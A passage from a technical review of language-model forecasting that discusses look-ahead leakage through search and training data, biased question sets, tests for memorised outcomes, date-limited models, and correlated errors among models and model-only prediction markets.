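Given the stored evidence, every model forecast worse than the market, which scored 0.176 (lower is better). Four models scored between 0.217 and 0.244 on their last forecasts, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had settled, scored 0.208. The average of the four models was also worse than the market, and a blend that gave the market price 80% of the weight scored 0.179, no better than the price alone. A trader who bet whenever a model disagreed with the price by more than five points, and sold two days later, would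 have lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar. Without any evidence, every model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

The models could not choose their own searches, which probably made their forecasts worse. Tao and colleagues used a language model to explain the forecasts that did worst relative to the market, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading. In one case, the stored pages projected first-week sales of at most 46,000 for an album, while traders put a 99% chance on more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. The model explaining the gaps had access to the outcomes, which may have made the missing facts look easier to find than they were.

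Gemini's score ranged from 0.212 with the Parallel search service to 0.255 with Serper. That difference of 0.043 is larger than the 0.027 separating the four models when they used the same evidence. Most of it came from Serper's poor results, but four in five web addresses appeared in only one service's results. An analyst who changes search service partway through a series could therefore introduce a jump unrelated to the event.

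Tao and colleagues also tested how a model's memory affects its forecasts. When Gemini was given only the newest results, its probability moved by an average of 8.4 points between forecasts, in the same direction as the market only half the time. When it was also given its previous forecast and its own notes, the average move fell to 4.5 points and matched the market's direction 59% of the time. Accuracy improved only slightly. Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before the Norwegian central bank's September decision, all four models' notes repeatedly emphasized softer inflation and their probabilities of a rate rise drifted down, while the market's rose and the bank went on to raise rates. The models did not become more accurate as the events approached.

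Storing search results is cheap. Tao and colleagues spent about $130 on searches, or 21 cents each time they collected results for a question. At that rate, weekly collection for fifty events would cost about $550 a year. An analyst can't go back and collect the results for earlier weeks, so anyone who may want a series free of later information in 2028 should start storing results now.

### Remedies for dates already past

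For earlier dates, a researcher has to rebuild the evidence. The table compares the main options with storing results at the time.

| Method | Later text on pages | Today's ranking of old pages | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results stored at the time | excluded | excluded | no coverage before storing began |
| Dated news archive, keyword search | excluded | excluded | misses many specialist sites |
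| Dated archive, present-day search engine | excluded | remains | misses pages outside the archive |
| Live search, second model as filter | mostly removed | remains | loses legitimate evidence |
| Date filter alone | often remains | remains | almost none |

The easiest upgrade to an existing system is to add a second model that filters search results. *OracleProto* gives this model each result and the as-of date, but not the question or its answer. The model removes any result that mentions an event, plan or speculation tied to a later date, and also removes doubtful cases. In a random sample of 10,000 results that passed the filter, a stronger model flagged 137 (1.37%) as containing later facts. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results the stronger model had cleared. The cleared results could still have a leak rate of about 0.3%, since a sample of 1,000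 could miss leaks that rare, so the true total could be nearer 1.7%.

The 1.37% leak rate is per search result, and a forecast uses several. In a related experiment, about seven results per forecast passed the same filter. If leaks were independent, about 9% of forecasts would include at least one, or about five forecasts a year in a weekly series. In practice, leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many leaks have nothing to do with the answer.

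In that experiment, four models answered 300 questions, mostly multiple choice. Their scores out of 100 were 41 to 45 without search, 72 to 73 with a date filter alone, and 56 to 61 when the second model also filtered the results. Between 40% and 60% of the apparent gain from search remained. The drop of 13 to 16 points was larger than the whole spread between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark. Leaks do not account for all of the drop, because the second model kept only 40% to 43% of the results. Along with later news, it removed election timetables and experts' predictions, which a forecaster needs. It also made plain mistakes, such as removing a page from September 2025 for being later than April 2026. The extra model calls added about 15% to the cost of the forecasts.

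A filter can bias the evidence even when it removes every leak. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an article that originally pointed towards the wrong outcome and whose publisher later corrected it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version. In a backtest, the filter removes the corrected article, so the system sees neither version and avoids a mistake it might have made.

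The bias is worse if the filter is given the answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that removes later pages and any page that reveals the outcome. According to Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, this filter withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast was right. Such a filter would leave the forecaster with a larger share of predictions that turned out wrong.

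More safeguards help to some extent. Besides using a date filter and a second model, the system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* limits data tools, such as share price histories, to values before the as-of date and blocks the websites that settle the questions. The method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* checks individual claims and uses only the verified ones in the final forecast. None of these methods changes how a present-day search engine ranks old pages.

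An archive of pages saved before the forecast date avoids altered text and, with a simple enough search method, altered rankings. Wang and colleagues built one for forecasts as of 1 July 2026, using 20.1 million news pages captured before that date and the last earlier version of each of 684 Wikipedia articles. Their search counts matching words and takes its word statistics only from the archive, so later events cannot affect the ranking. They note that an earlier benchmark, BTF-2, also stores its pages but orders them by live Google results, which its developers acknowledge could leak later information.

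Eight models answered 287 questions with the archive, with live search screened by a second model, with both, and with neither. The archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement from using both. Screened live search did slightly better than the archive for all eight models, but no model did significantly better with both sources than with either one. Clean evidence is therefore useful, even though clean pages had added almost nothing for a weaker model in the audit. The archive was least adequate on technology, health and culture, where the decisive facts are often on company and regulator websites.

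On the 54 questions that had a Polymarket price, the best three of these models scored slightly better than the market. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on stored evidence, because 54 questions are too few to establish a lead, and these models could choose their own searches and read whole pages. The geopolitics results matter more for a sanctions series. On those questions, searching helped little or made forecasts worse on average, perhaps because so much of the coverage was commentary and competing predictions.

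An archive of news in English may also contain little about a small country. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of websites, can fill some gaps, but according to *TimeWarp* (2026), it returns errors for pages it never saved and limits how fast a program can fetch copies. The Wayback Machine is more useful to a researcher who already knows which ministry's page to look up than to a system that must search freely.

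Even a perfect archive can reveal the answer if the as-of date is too late. *OracleProto* sets this date to the day before a question's recorded resolution. For the question about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, the as-of date was 7 June, and a race report published that day named them. One configuration found the report and was right every time, while another that did not search was wrong every time. Researchers should therefore count back from the first public report of an event, not from the date the question was resolved.

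### What a back-filled series can show

Suppose the researcher back-fills the sanctions series with ordinary date-filtered search and finds that it rose months before each round of sanctions. The search results may have included later reports of the sanctions, so the rise is not evidence of foresight. It also doesn't show when the risk increased, since a jump in March may come from an article updated in June. Comparisons between 2021 and 2025 are unsafe for the reasons above, and so are comparisons between countries that suffered sanctions and countries that did not. Open questions have the same problem, because a value for 2021 can reflect news from 2025 even if nobody yet knows the final outcome.

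When search leaks later information, a bad backtest result is more informative than a good one, because leaks usually help a forecaster. A system that cannot beat the historical rate with leaky search is unlikely to beat it live. A system that beats well-traded market prices by a wide margin in a backtest, as Gemini did with Exa's filtered results, probably retrieved some of the answers.

The researcher can measure the leakage by running a live test for a few months, then back-filling the same weeks with the same model and ordinary search. If the back-filled forecasts are clearly more accurate than the live ones, the difference is an estimate of how much the later information improved accuracy, and values for older dates are probably at least as contaminated. In the test by Tao and colleagues, the Brier score was 0.224 for the live forecasts and 0.080 for the back-filled ones.

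If ordinary search fails this check, the researcher can rebuild the series using keyword search over a dated archive. This removes leaks through search, but not anything the model learned about later events in training.

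## Hindsight contamination from training and from the choice of questions

Hindsight contamination occurs when later information reaches a backtest through the model's training or through the choice of questions. A forecast dated 4 October 2021 can reflect later events even if the model is given only pages saved before that day. If the model's training ended in December 2025, its training text described Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed, and nobody can remove that text from its training. A researcher working in 2026 may also add hindsight, because it is natural to build series for the countries where something happened.

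### Questions chosen after the fact

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem of question choice with Queen Elizabeth II. In 2021 a forecaster could sensibly ask whether she would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model tested in 2025 on questions that have already been resolved can deduce from the test date alone that the answer is no.

Questions about whether something will happen before a distant deadline have the opposite bias, toward yes, when a test includes only settled questions. Halawi and colleagues tested their 2024 system on questions that settled between June 2023 and January 2024, but did not remove those with much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. By January 2024, that question could have settled only as yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the set had settled early. In another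 benchmark, PROPHET, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had settled by August 2024.

The effect on an average score is modest. If the early questions were as hard as the rest, a system with a Brier score of 0.179 that got all of them exactly right would improve by about 0.007 in the first case and 0.018 in the second. But for rare events, the selection can remove every question whose answer is no. Suppose a researcher in December 2026 asks whether each of fifty countries will have a coup by the end of 2030, and keeps the questions that have already settled. Only countries that have had a coup will remain, so a forecaster who answers 90% to everything will score very well. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the test date. For the coup questions, that means waiting until the deadline has passed.

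Some benchmarks avoid the shortage of settled questions by having a language model write new ones from news reports, worded as if asked before the event. But newspapers mostly report things that happened. A dataset by Dai, Teehan and Ren includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that in October, so anyone who knows how the dataset was made will answer yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset is this specific, though they admit the judgement is subjective.

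They measured the shortcuts by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and testing it on the later ones. It had no access to news and predated the outcomes. On four-way multiple-choice questions from the set, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Paleka and colleagues wrote new questions with a better model and better prompts, the figure fell to 55%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 55% and 59% respectively. Questions that people wrote in advance seem to reveal much less about their answers.

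Question sets built from news also leave out questions that somebody would have asked at the time. A company that closes in early 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so hardly any generated questions will be about its third-quarter revenue, which would be zero. Adding altered versions of each question with the opposite answer corrects part of the bias, but these versions are as oddly specific as the originals.

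A researcher who back-fills a sanctions series for the twenty countries most in the news in 2026 is choosing countries with hindsight. A question's wording can also reveal what happened later. Asking whether the United States will ban Russian oil by April 2022 suggests that somebody later found the ban worth asking about. It is safer to choose countries by a rule that could have been applied in 2021, such as a minimum volume of trade, and to ask the same question about each of them every week.

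### When training really ended

Fixing the questions does not change what the model remembers. Using only dates after the model's training cutoff would address this, but the published cutoff is unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date, and do not guarantee that the model knows nothing later. It may not account for human feedback collected after the main body of training text. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because each stage of training used text from a different period.

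A language model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, first answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues added an instruction that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the correct city. The meeting was not announced until 8 November, though they concede that the model could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. A developer's standing instructions to a chatbot can also contain later facts. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training ended in November 2024.

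The release date is a firm limit on the training data of any model whose weights do not change afterwards. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Starting tests at either point shortens a test period that was already short, because developers now finish training closer to release and replace their models sooner.

Each as-of date in a series has to fall after the model's training ended. Otherwise, as with the TimeSeek contracts, a model that cannot have memorised the answer may still have learned what happened between the as-of date and the end of its training.

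### Telling a model to forget

Avoiding hindsight contamination would be much easier if a model could ignore what it had learned after a given date when instructed to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 questions had settled before the models' earliest training cutoff, and 276 settled after the latest. The prompt told each model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

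The models did much better on questions that had settled before their training cutoffs. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage overall. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, probably because training text covers elections and wars heavily. For politics, the remaining gap in Brier score was 0.111.

Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference. Models trained to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064), even though their written reasoning contained slightly fewer references to later events. The absence of anything dated after 2021 in a model's explanation is therefore weak evidence that it did not use later knowledge.

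Part of the remaining gap may reflect question difficulty rather than contamination, since someone who knew nothing after January 2023 would find questions about 2023 easier than questions about 2025. Li and colleagues checked difficulty with early forecasts from the Metaculus crowd, which scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the two groups, but the crowd had current news for both. Their other evidence for contamination is stronger. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, trained into January 2025, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, trained to September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions later than either model's training, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

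Gemini 2.5 Flash plainly showed hindsight when it gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications, which came in March of that year. Li and colleagues also present a 4% forecast for a lasting ceasefire in Ukraine by the end of 2023 as a sign of hindsight, but this is weaker evidence because a careful forecaster might have given 4% at the time.

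### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

TimeSPEC, the method in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, checks the claims behind a forecast instead of relying on the model to ignore later information. A model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with its reasoning. A supervisor splits the reasoning into claims, looks up when each became public, and rejects any that became public after the as-of date. If it rejects any, the model searches again and the supervisor checks the new draft. The final forecast uses only the question and the approved claims.

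The paper weights each claim by how much the forecast changes when the claim is added to various combinations of the others. It measures leakage as the share of the total weight that comes from later information. On 1,942 questions that had settled before the models' cutoffs, leakage with date-filtered search alone was 13.1% for Qwen3.5-35B and 4.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. TimeSPEC cut these shares to 1.8% and 0.8%, but the Brier scores got slightly worse, rising from 0.146 to 0.161 for Qwen and from 0.158 to 0.161 for Claude.

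The effect was much larger when the outcome had been unforeseeable. In the paper's stock test, Qwen ranked American stocks, as of 1 December 2019, by their expected returns over the next six months, a period that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On a scale where random ordering scores 0.5, Qwen scored 0.724 with date-filtered search, and 73.3% of its weighted reasoning came from information from after that date. TimeSPEC lowered the score to 0.613 and the share to 12.2%. It barely changed accuracy on US Supreme Court rulings, where most of the useful evidence is old precedent.

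The paper treats 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic, but it has no such analyst to compare with. The measure also covers only what the model writes down, and Li and colleagues found that a forecast can be contaminated even when the written reasoning is clean. The model that weighs the approved claims from 2019 was still trained on text about 2020, and the paper acknowledges that its method blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

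### Why scores before and after the cutoff prove little

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff cannot by itself establish whether it remembered answers. Many researchers use this check and conclude that the model did remember answers if it scores much better on the earlier questions.

One study scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised an outcome. It split each model's questions into an older and a newer half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, relative to the human crowd, by up to 0.061, because their knowledge was more up to date for those questions. The usual check for contamination would have wrongly flagged these four models.

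The argument in general form starts from

observed Brier score = honest Brier score − saving from memory.

A model has no memory of outcomes after its cutoff, so its observed score there is its honest score, meaning its score without help from memory. Before the cutoff, researchers see only the honest score minus the help from memory. Suppose a model scores 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.20 after. Its honest score on the earlier questions might be 0.12, with no help from memory, because it knew the background to those events well. It might also be 0.20, with memory lowering the score by 0.08, or 0.26, with memory lowering it by 0.14. All three fit the data equally well, and more questions would measure the 0.12 more precisely without showing which is right. Equal scores before and after the cutoff would not rule out help from memory either, since memory may have offset earlier questions that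 were harder for the model.

Separating memory from legitimate knowledge requires information from outside the backtest, such as the model's training cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error there is a sign of memory. Li and colleagues found such rises at each model's own cutoff, 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, but they used quarterly averages, which could make it hard to tell a jump from a gradual change.

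Zhang and Stadie looked for such jumps in several leading models. They compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made live, and its advantage over them shrank by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, against 339 after it. When they compared GPT-5.5 with other developers' models, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. When the same method was applied to dated programming problems, the pass rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by about nine points at their own cutoffs and nowhere else.

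The other models showed no significant jump in forecasting scores, but the tests could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11. GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020 in October 2025, so a model could gain more than that from memory and still pass. The jump can also understate the gain from memory because the training text has little about the last few weeks before the cutoff, or because everyone knew an outcome before the question officially settled.

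The other source of outside information is a clean comparison model, which cannot have memorised any of the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge becomes outdated in the same way. Suppose its score worsens by 0.05, from 0.19 on the earlier questions to 0.24 on the later ones, while the suspect model's worsens by 0.08, from 0.12 to 0.20. The extra 0.03 is the estimated help from memory, and adding it to the suspect model's score on the earlier questions gives a corrected score of 0.15. The two models need not be equally good, because the method compares changes in score.

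The estimated memory effect depends on the choice of comparison model. Zhang and Stadie found no significant effect in Qwen3.5-35B when they compared it with GPT-5, which they had picked before seeing the results because its knowledge aged similarly. With the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimate rose to 0.055. An old model knows so little about recent events that its scores hardly depend on when a question settled, so the newer model's legitimate advantage looks like memory.

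### A faint memory is enough

A model does not have to remember an answer outright for its score to improve. Zhang and Stadie describe the contaminated forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast h and the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

P = (1 − w)h + wy,

where w is the share of the distance to the outcome that memory covers. The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score is (1 − w)²(h − y)² and the saving is

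(h − y)² × w(2 − w).

A forecast of 0.3, made without memory of the outcome, has a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, it becomes 0.65 and its score falls 75%, to 0.1225. Moving it only 30% of the way lowers the score by 51%.

They tested the formula by training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B received the same extra training text, including news-style articles about 988 questions, except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. One article per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. The improvement was thirteen times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest. The formula predicted the pattern well except on the hardest questions, where w was only 0.16, compared with about 0.5 on the others.

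Even that lower figure would distort a coup series. If a forecast made without hindsight is 2% and the coup happens, a w of 0.16 raises the forecast to about 18%. If there is no coup, it falls to 1.7%. The series would appear to warn of coups that nobody foresaw. Yet if 2% of countries have coups, the average Brier score improves by only about 0.006, far too little for either of Zhang and Stadie's comparisons to detect. An audit that finds no contamination is therefore weak evidence that forecasts of rare events are free of it.

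### Tests that economists use

Economists call the same problem look-ahead bias, and they have studied it closely because it can make a trading strategy look very profitable in a backtest. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tests a model's recall directly. On 28 July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Backtesting the model on the Kodak headline would therefore reveal very little about its judgement.

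The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the combined probability it gives to "up" and "down" measures recall. Average recall was well above zero for the years in the training text and fell almost to zero right after the December 2023 cutoff. Gao and colleagues then found that the model's forecasts from news headlines predicted share prices better when recall was higher. An increase in recall of one standard deviation strengthened the link between forecast and next-day return by about a third, and this effect vanished after the cutoff.

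The sanctions researcher could ask, for each country and month, whether new sanctions followed, and treat confident answers as a warning that the model may remember the outcomes. This test requires a model that reveals its answer probabilities. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past economic growth, giving only a date. Models trained on text from before those dates could not know the answers, but they still reached an AUC of up to 0.64 (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking) by relying on general expectations about different periods. A recall score should therefore be compared with that of a model that cannot remember the outcomes.

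*Fake Date Tests* (2026) gives a model the same economic data with different pretended current dates, because a forecast based only on those data should not change. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio purely from the returns the model remembers, to measure how much profit memory alone would produce. A researcher could do the same with sanctions by recording what the model recalls and checking how closely the back-filled series follows it.

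Some economists remove names and dates from the text so that the model cannot recognise the event. For sanctions, this would also remove most of what a forecaster needs, because a threat against "Country A" is hard to assess without knowing which country it is.

### Models trained only up to a date

The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the as-of date. Researchers have built several families of such models, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a Polish model limited to text from before 1918, surveys some of them.

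| Model family | Training text ends | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | each year, 2011 to 2022 | about 0.1 billion |
| ChronoGPT | each year, 1999 to 2024 | 1.5 billion |
| DatedGPT | each year, 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion |
| Point-in-time models | each year, 2013 to 2024 | up to 4 billion |
| Ranke-4B | several dates, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion |

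For a series that starts in 2021, the yearly model families matter more than the historical models, which mainly interest historians and researchers who study how models learn. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built one historical model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how surprising later events were to a model trained on no text from after 1930.

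Hindsight can enter a model when it is taught to follow instructions, because the training examples usually come from people or modern models with knowledge of later events. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch and limited the instruction examples to words from a document of the right year, plus simple connecting words. They still used modern models to choose the documents and write the examples, so a little hindsight may remain in the selection.

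Researchers can use these models to measure how much hindsight improves apparent performance. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT classify more than 61,000 news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. When they classified each year's headlines with the model trained up to the year before, a typical increase in the signal predicted a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When they used the 2024 model for every year, the figure rose to 0.330. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) similarly recommends comparing ChronoGPT with ordinary models of about the same size. Larger models probably remember more, so the bias in a leading model could be greater.

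It is doubtful that date-limited models can make good forecasts themselves. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained their largest model on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and conclude that avoiding hindsight reduces performance very little. However, on seven standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, it averaged 58.1%, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 54.4% against 81.8%. Gemma-3-4B is itself far weaker than the models that now compete with professional forecasters. A date-limited model with 4 billion parameters could perhaps rate how threatening each week's headlines sound, which would produce an index of tension free of hindsight but not a probability of sanctions.

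Older ordinary models are a useful compromise. Llama-3.3-70B is much larger than any date-limited model, and Gao and colleagues' test suggests that it contains almost no information from after 2023. A researcher could use it for 2024 and switch to newer models as the training period of each one ends, though the series might jump at each change of model.

### Which dates each remedy makes usable

Suppose the sanctions series runs from January 2021 to December 2026, the search results come from a dated archive, and the main model has a stated cutoff of December 2025.

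| Remedy | Dates it makes usable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff plus three months | April 2026 onwards | the real cutoff may be later |
| Model's release date | from release onwards | leaves the shortest stretch |
| Older models, each used only after its own training | early 2024 onwards, starting with Llama-3.3-70B | weaker forecasts and jumps between models |
| Date-limited models | the whole series | much weaker forecasts |
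| Instruction to ignore later knowledge | none | fails most on politics |
| Claim checking | none with confidence | memory still affects the weighing of evidence |
| Test for a jump at the cutoff, or a clean comparison model | none directly | corrects an average score, not the weekly values |
| Recall test | none directly, but identifies the most suspect dates | misses faint memories |

Tests that estimate the effect of memory help in judging a forecasting system, but they cannot correct a series. Even if we know that hindsight improved the average Brier score by 0.03, we cannot tell whether the value for 14 February 2022 should have been 20% or 60%. Subtracting a constant from every value would be wrong, because memory raises forecasts before events that happened and lowers them before events that did not.

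For 2021 to 2023, the researcher has to choose between strong models whose training data may include the outcome and weaker models trained before it. Records made at the time, such as archived prices or Metaculus forecasts, will often give a better measure of the risk people saw, even if few people took part.

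## Correlated errors across models

A researcher who starts a series today, with no past values to fill in, avoids the problem of hindsight but still has to choose a model. Averaging the answers of several models helps only if the models make different mistakes, so that one forecast that is too high can offset another that is too low. If all of them classify a reshuffle of generals as routine when it is the first step of a coup, their average will also understate the probability of a coup.

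### What averaging removes

Let a forecaster's error be its forecast minus the true probability. Suppose that N forecasters have errors that average zero and have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The average of the N forecasts then has an error variance of

(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

Inside the square brackets, Nσ² is the sum of the forecasters' own variances and N(N − 1)rσ² is the sum of the covariances between them. The average of M independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/M. The two variances are equal when

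M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r),

and this M is the effective number of forecasters. Ten models with r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

The limit exists because the variance of the average also equals rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N. Adding forecasters shrinks the second term but not the first, so the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

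| Correlation r | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula leaves out any bias the forecasters share. If ten models overestimate coup risks by five points on average, their average forecast will also be five points too high, whatever r is. An analyst with enough resolved questions can measure a constant bias and subtract it. Shared errors that change direction from one question to the next are much harder to correct.

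### How closely different models' errors agree

The most direct measurement on forecasting questions is in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions from the title and background alone, without search. The correlation between models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty, which they may have remembered from training. All three also gave too much probability to "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

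Spiro puts the effective number of forecasters at about 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of such models grows (1/0.77). For three models, the formula gives about 1.2. The published scores, biases and correlations imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would give a Brier score of about 0.150, against 0.161 for Claude alone.

The high correlation in Spiro does not prove that the three models share misconceptions. Spiro measures each error against the outcome (1 or 0), since nobody knows the true probability. When an event happens, every forecaster's error is negative or zero, and when it does not, every error is positive or zero, so even unrelated forecasters will have correlated errors. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin flips, each independently picking a random number between 0 and 1 for each flip. The covariance of their errors is 0.25, the variance of the coin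 flip, and each error has a variance of 0.25 + 1/12, or about 0.33. The correlation is 0.75, almost as high as Spiro's.

Spiro's figure is therefore a fair guide to how much averaging improves a Brier score, because averaging cannot remove the randomness of the event itself, but it exaggerates how similar the models' mistakes are. The same problem affects the comparison with human forecasters, whose correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 Spiro takes from earlier research instead of calculating them for the 568 questions.

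Lee and colleagues compared the size of each error in TimeSeek and ignored its direction, which removes most of this effect. The correlation between a model's errors and the market price's errors ranged from 0.19 for Intellect-3 to 0.41 for Grok 4.1-fast, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.21. Models and traders therefore tend to be badly wrong on somewhat different questions. Lee and colleagues do not report correlations between one model's errors and another's.

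Another way to remove chance is to ask about facts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so one answer from each of thirty such models would be equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. For two answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.91. Each model's answers varied independently around its own average, but that average was wrong, and asking again could not correct it. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly mistaken, and removing them barely changed the models' shared errors.

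Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families, so replacing one company's model with another's may add less variety than an analyst expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial correlation in the wrong answers that 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another gave to multiple-choice questions. The correlation was higher between more accurate models, so the best models to include in a group of forecasters are also the most alike.

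### Why models make the same mistakes

The models in the Fermi and multiple-choice tests had no evidence in common, so their shared errors must come mostly from how developers build them. Spiro suggests three causes: overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback, and similar architecture. The data cannot show how much each contributes.

Forecasting systems that search for information can also make the same errors because they share sources. If two systems use the same news service, both will miss a report that the service does not carry. The twelve best of the 65 bots that Metaculus itself entered in the spring 2026 season of FutureEval all used one news service, AskNews. Public prices and commentary have a similar effect. If two systems start from a Polymarket price of 30% and that price is too low, both forecasts will be too low. Good Judgment complains that nobody has examined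 whether the top-ranked systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices.

### A market in which every trader is a language model

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested one suspected cause, training on human preferences. They first built markets whose only traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each offered one right answer and one wrong one. The traders took turns in random order for three rounds. An automatic market maker sold shares in both answers and set the price of answer i at

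exp(qᵢ/100) / [exp(q₁/100) + exp(q₂/100)],

where qᵢ is the number of shares in that answer sold so far.

Each trader started with $100, saw the current price, and bought shares in its chosen answer if its confidence was higher than the price. It spent a fraction of its money equal to the gap between the two. A trader with $100 and 95% confidence would spend $45 at a price of 50 cents and push the price to about 68 cents. Traders kept their winnings across 50 questions, so the accurate ones gained influence.

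The model copies trading in the market had an error correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for a single copy working alone. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the market showed no gain in accuracy. With 5, 10, 20 or 40 traders, accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, and the effective number of independent forecasters never rose above 1.5. Copies of a model that answered separately, outside any market, still had an average error correlation of 0.68, so watching the same price does not explain the correlation.

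Begin and colleagues then compared models before and after direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that shows a model pairs of answers and adjusts it to favour the one marked as better in the training data. For each model, the table gives the correlation between the errors of separate copies.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
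|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

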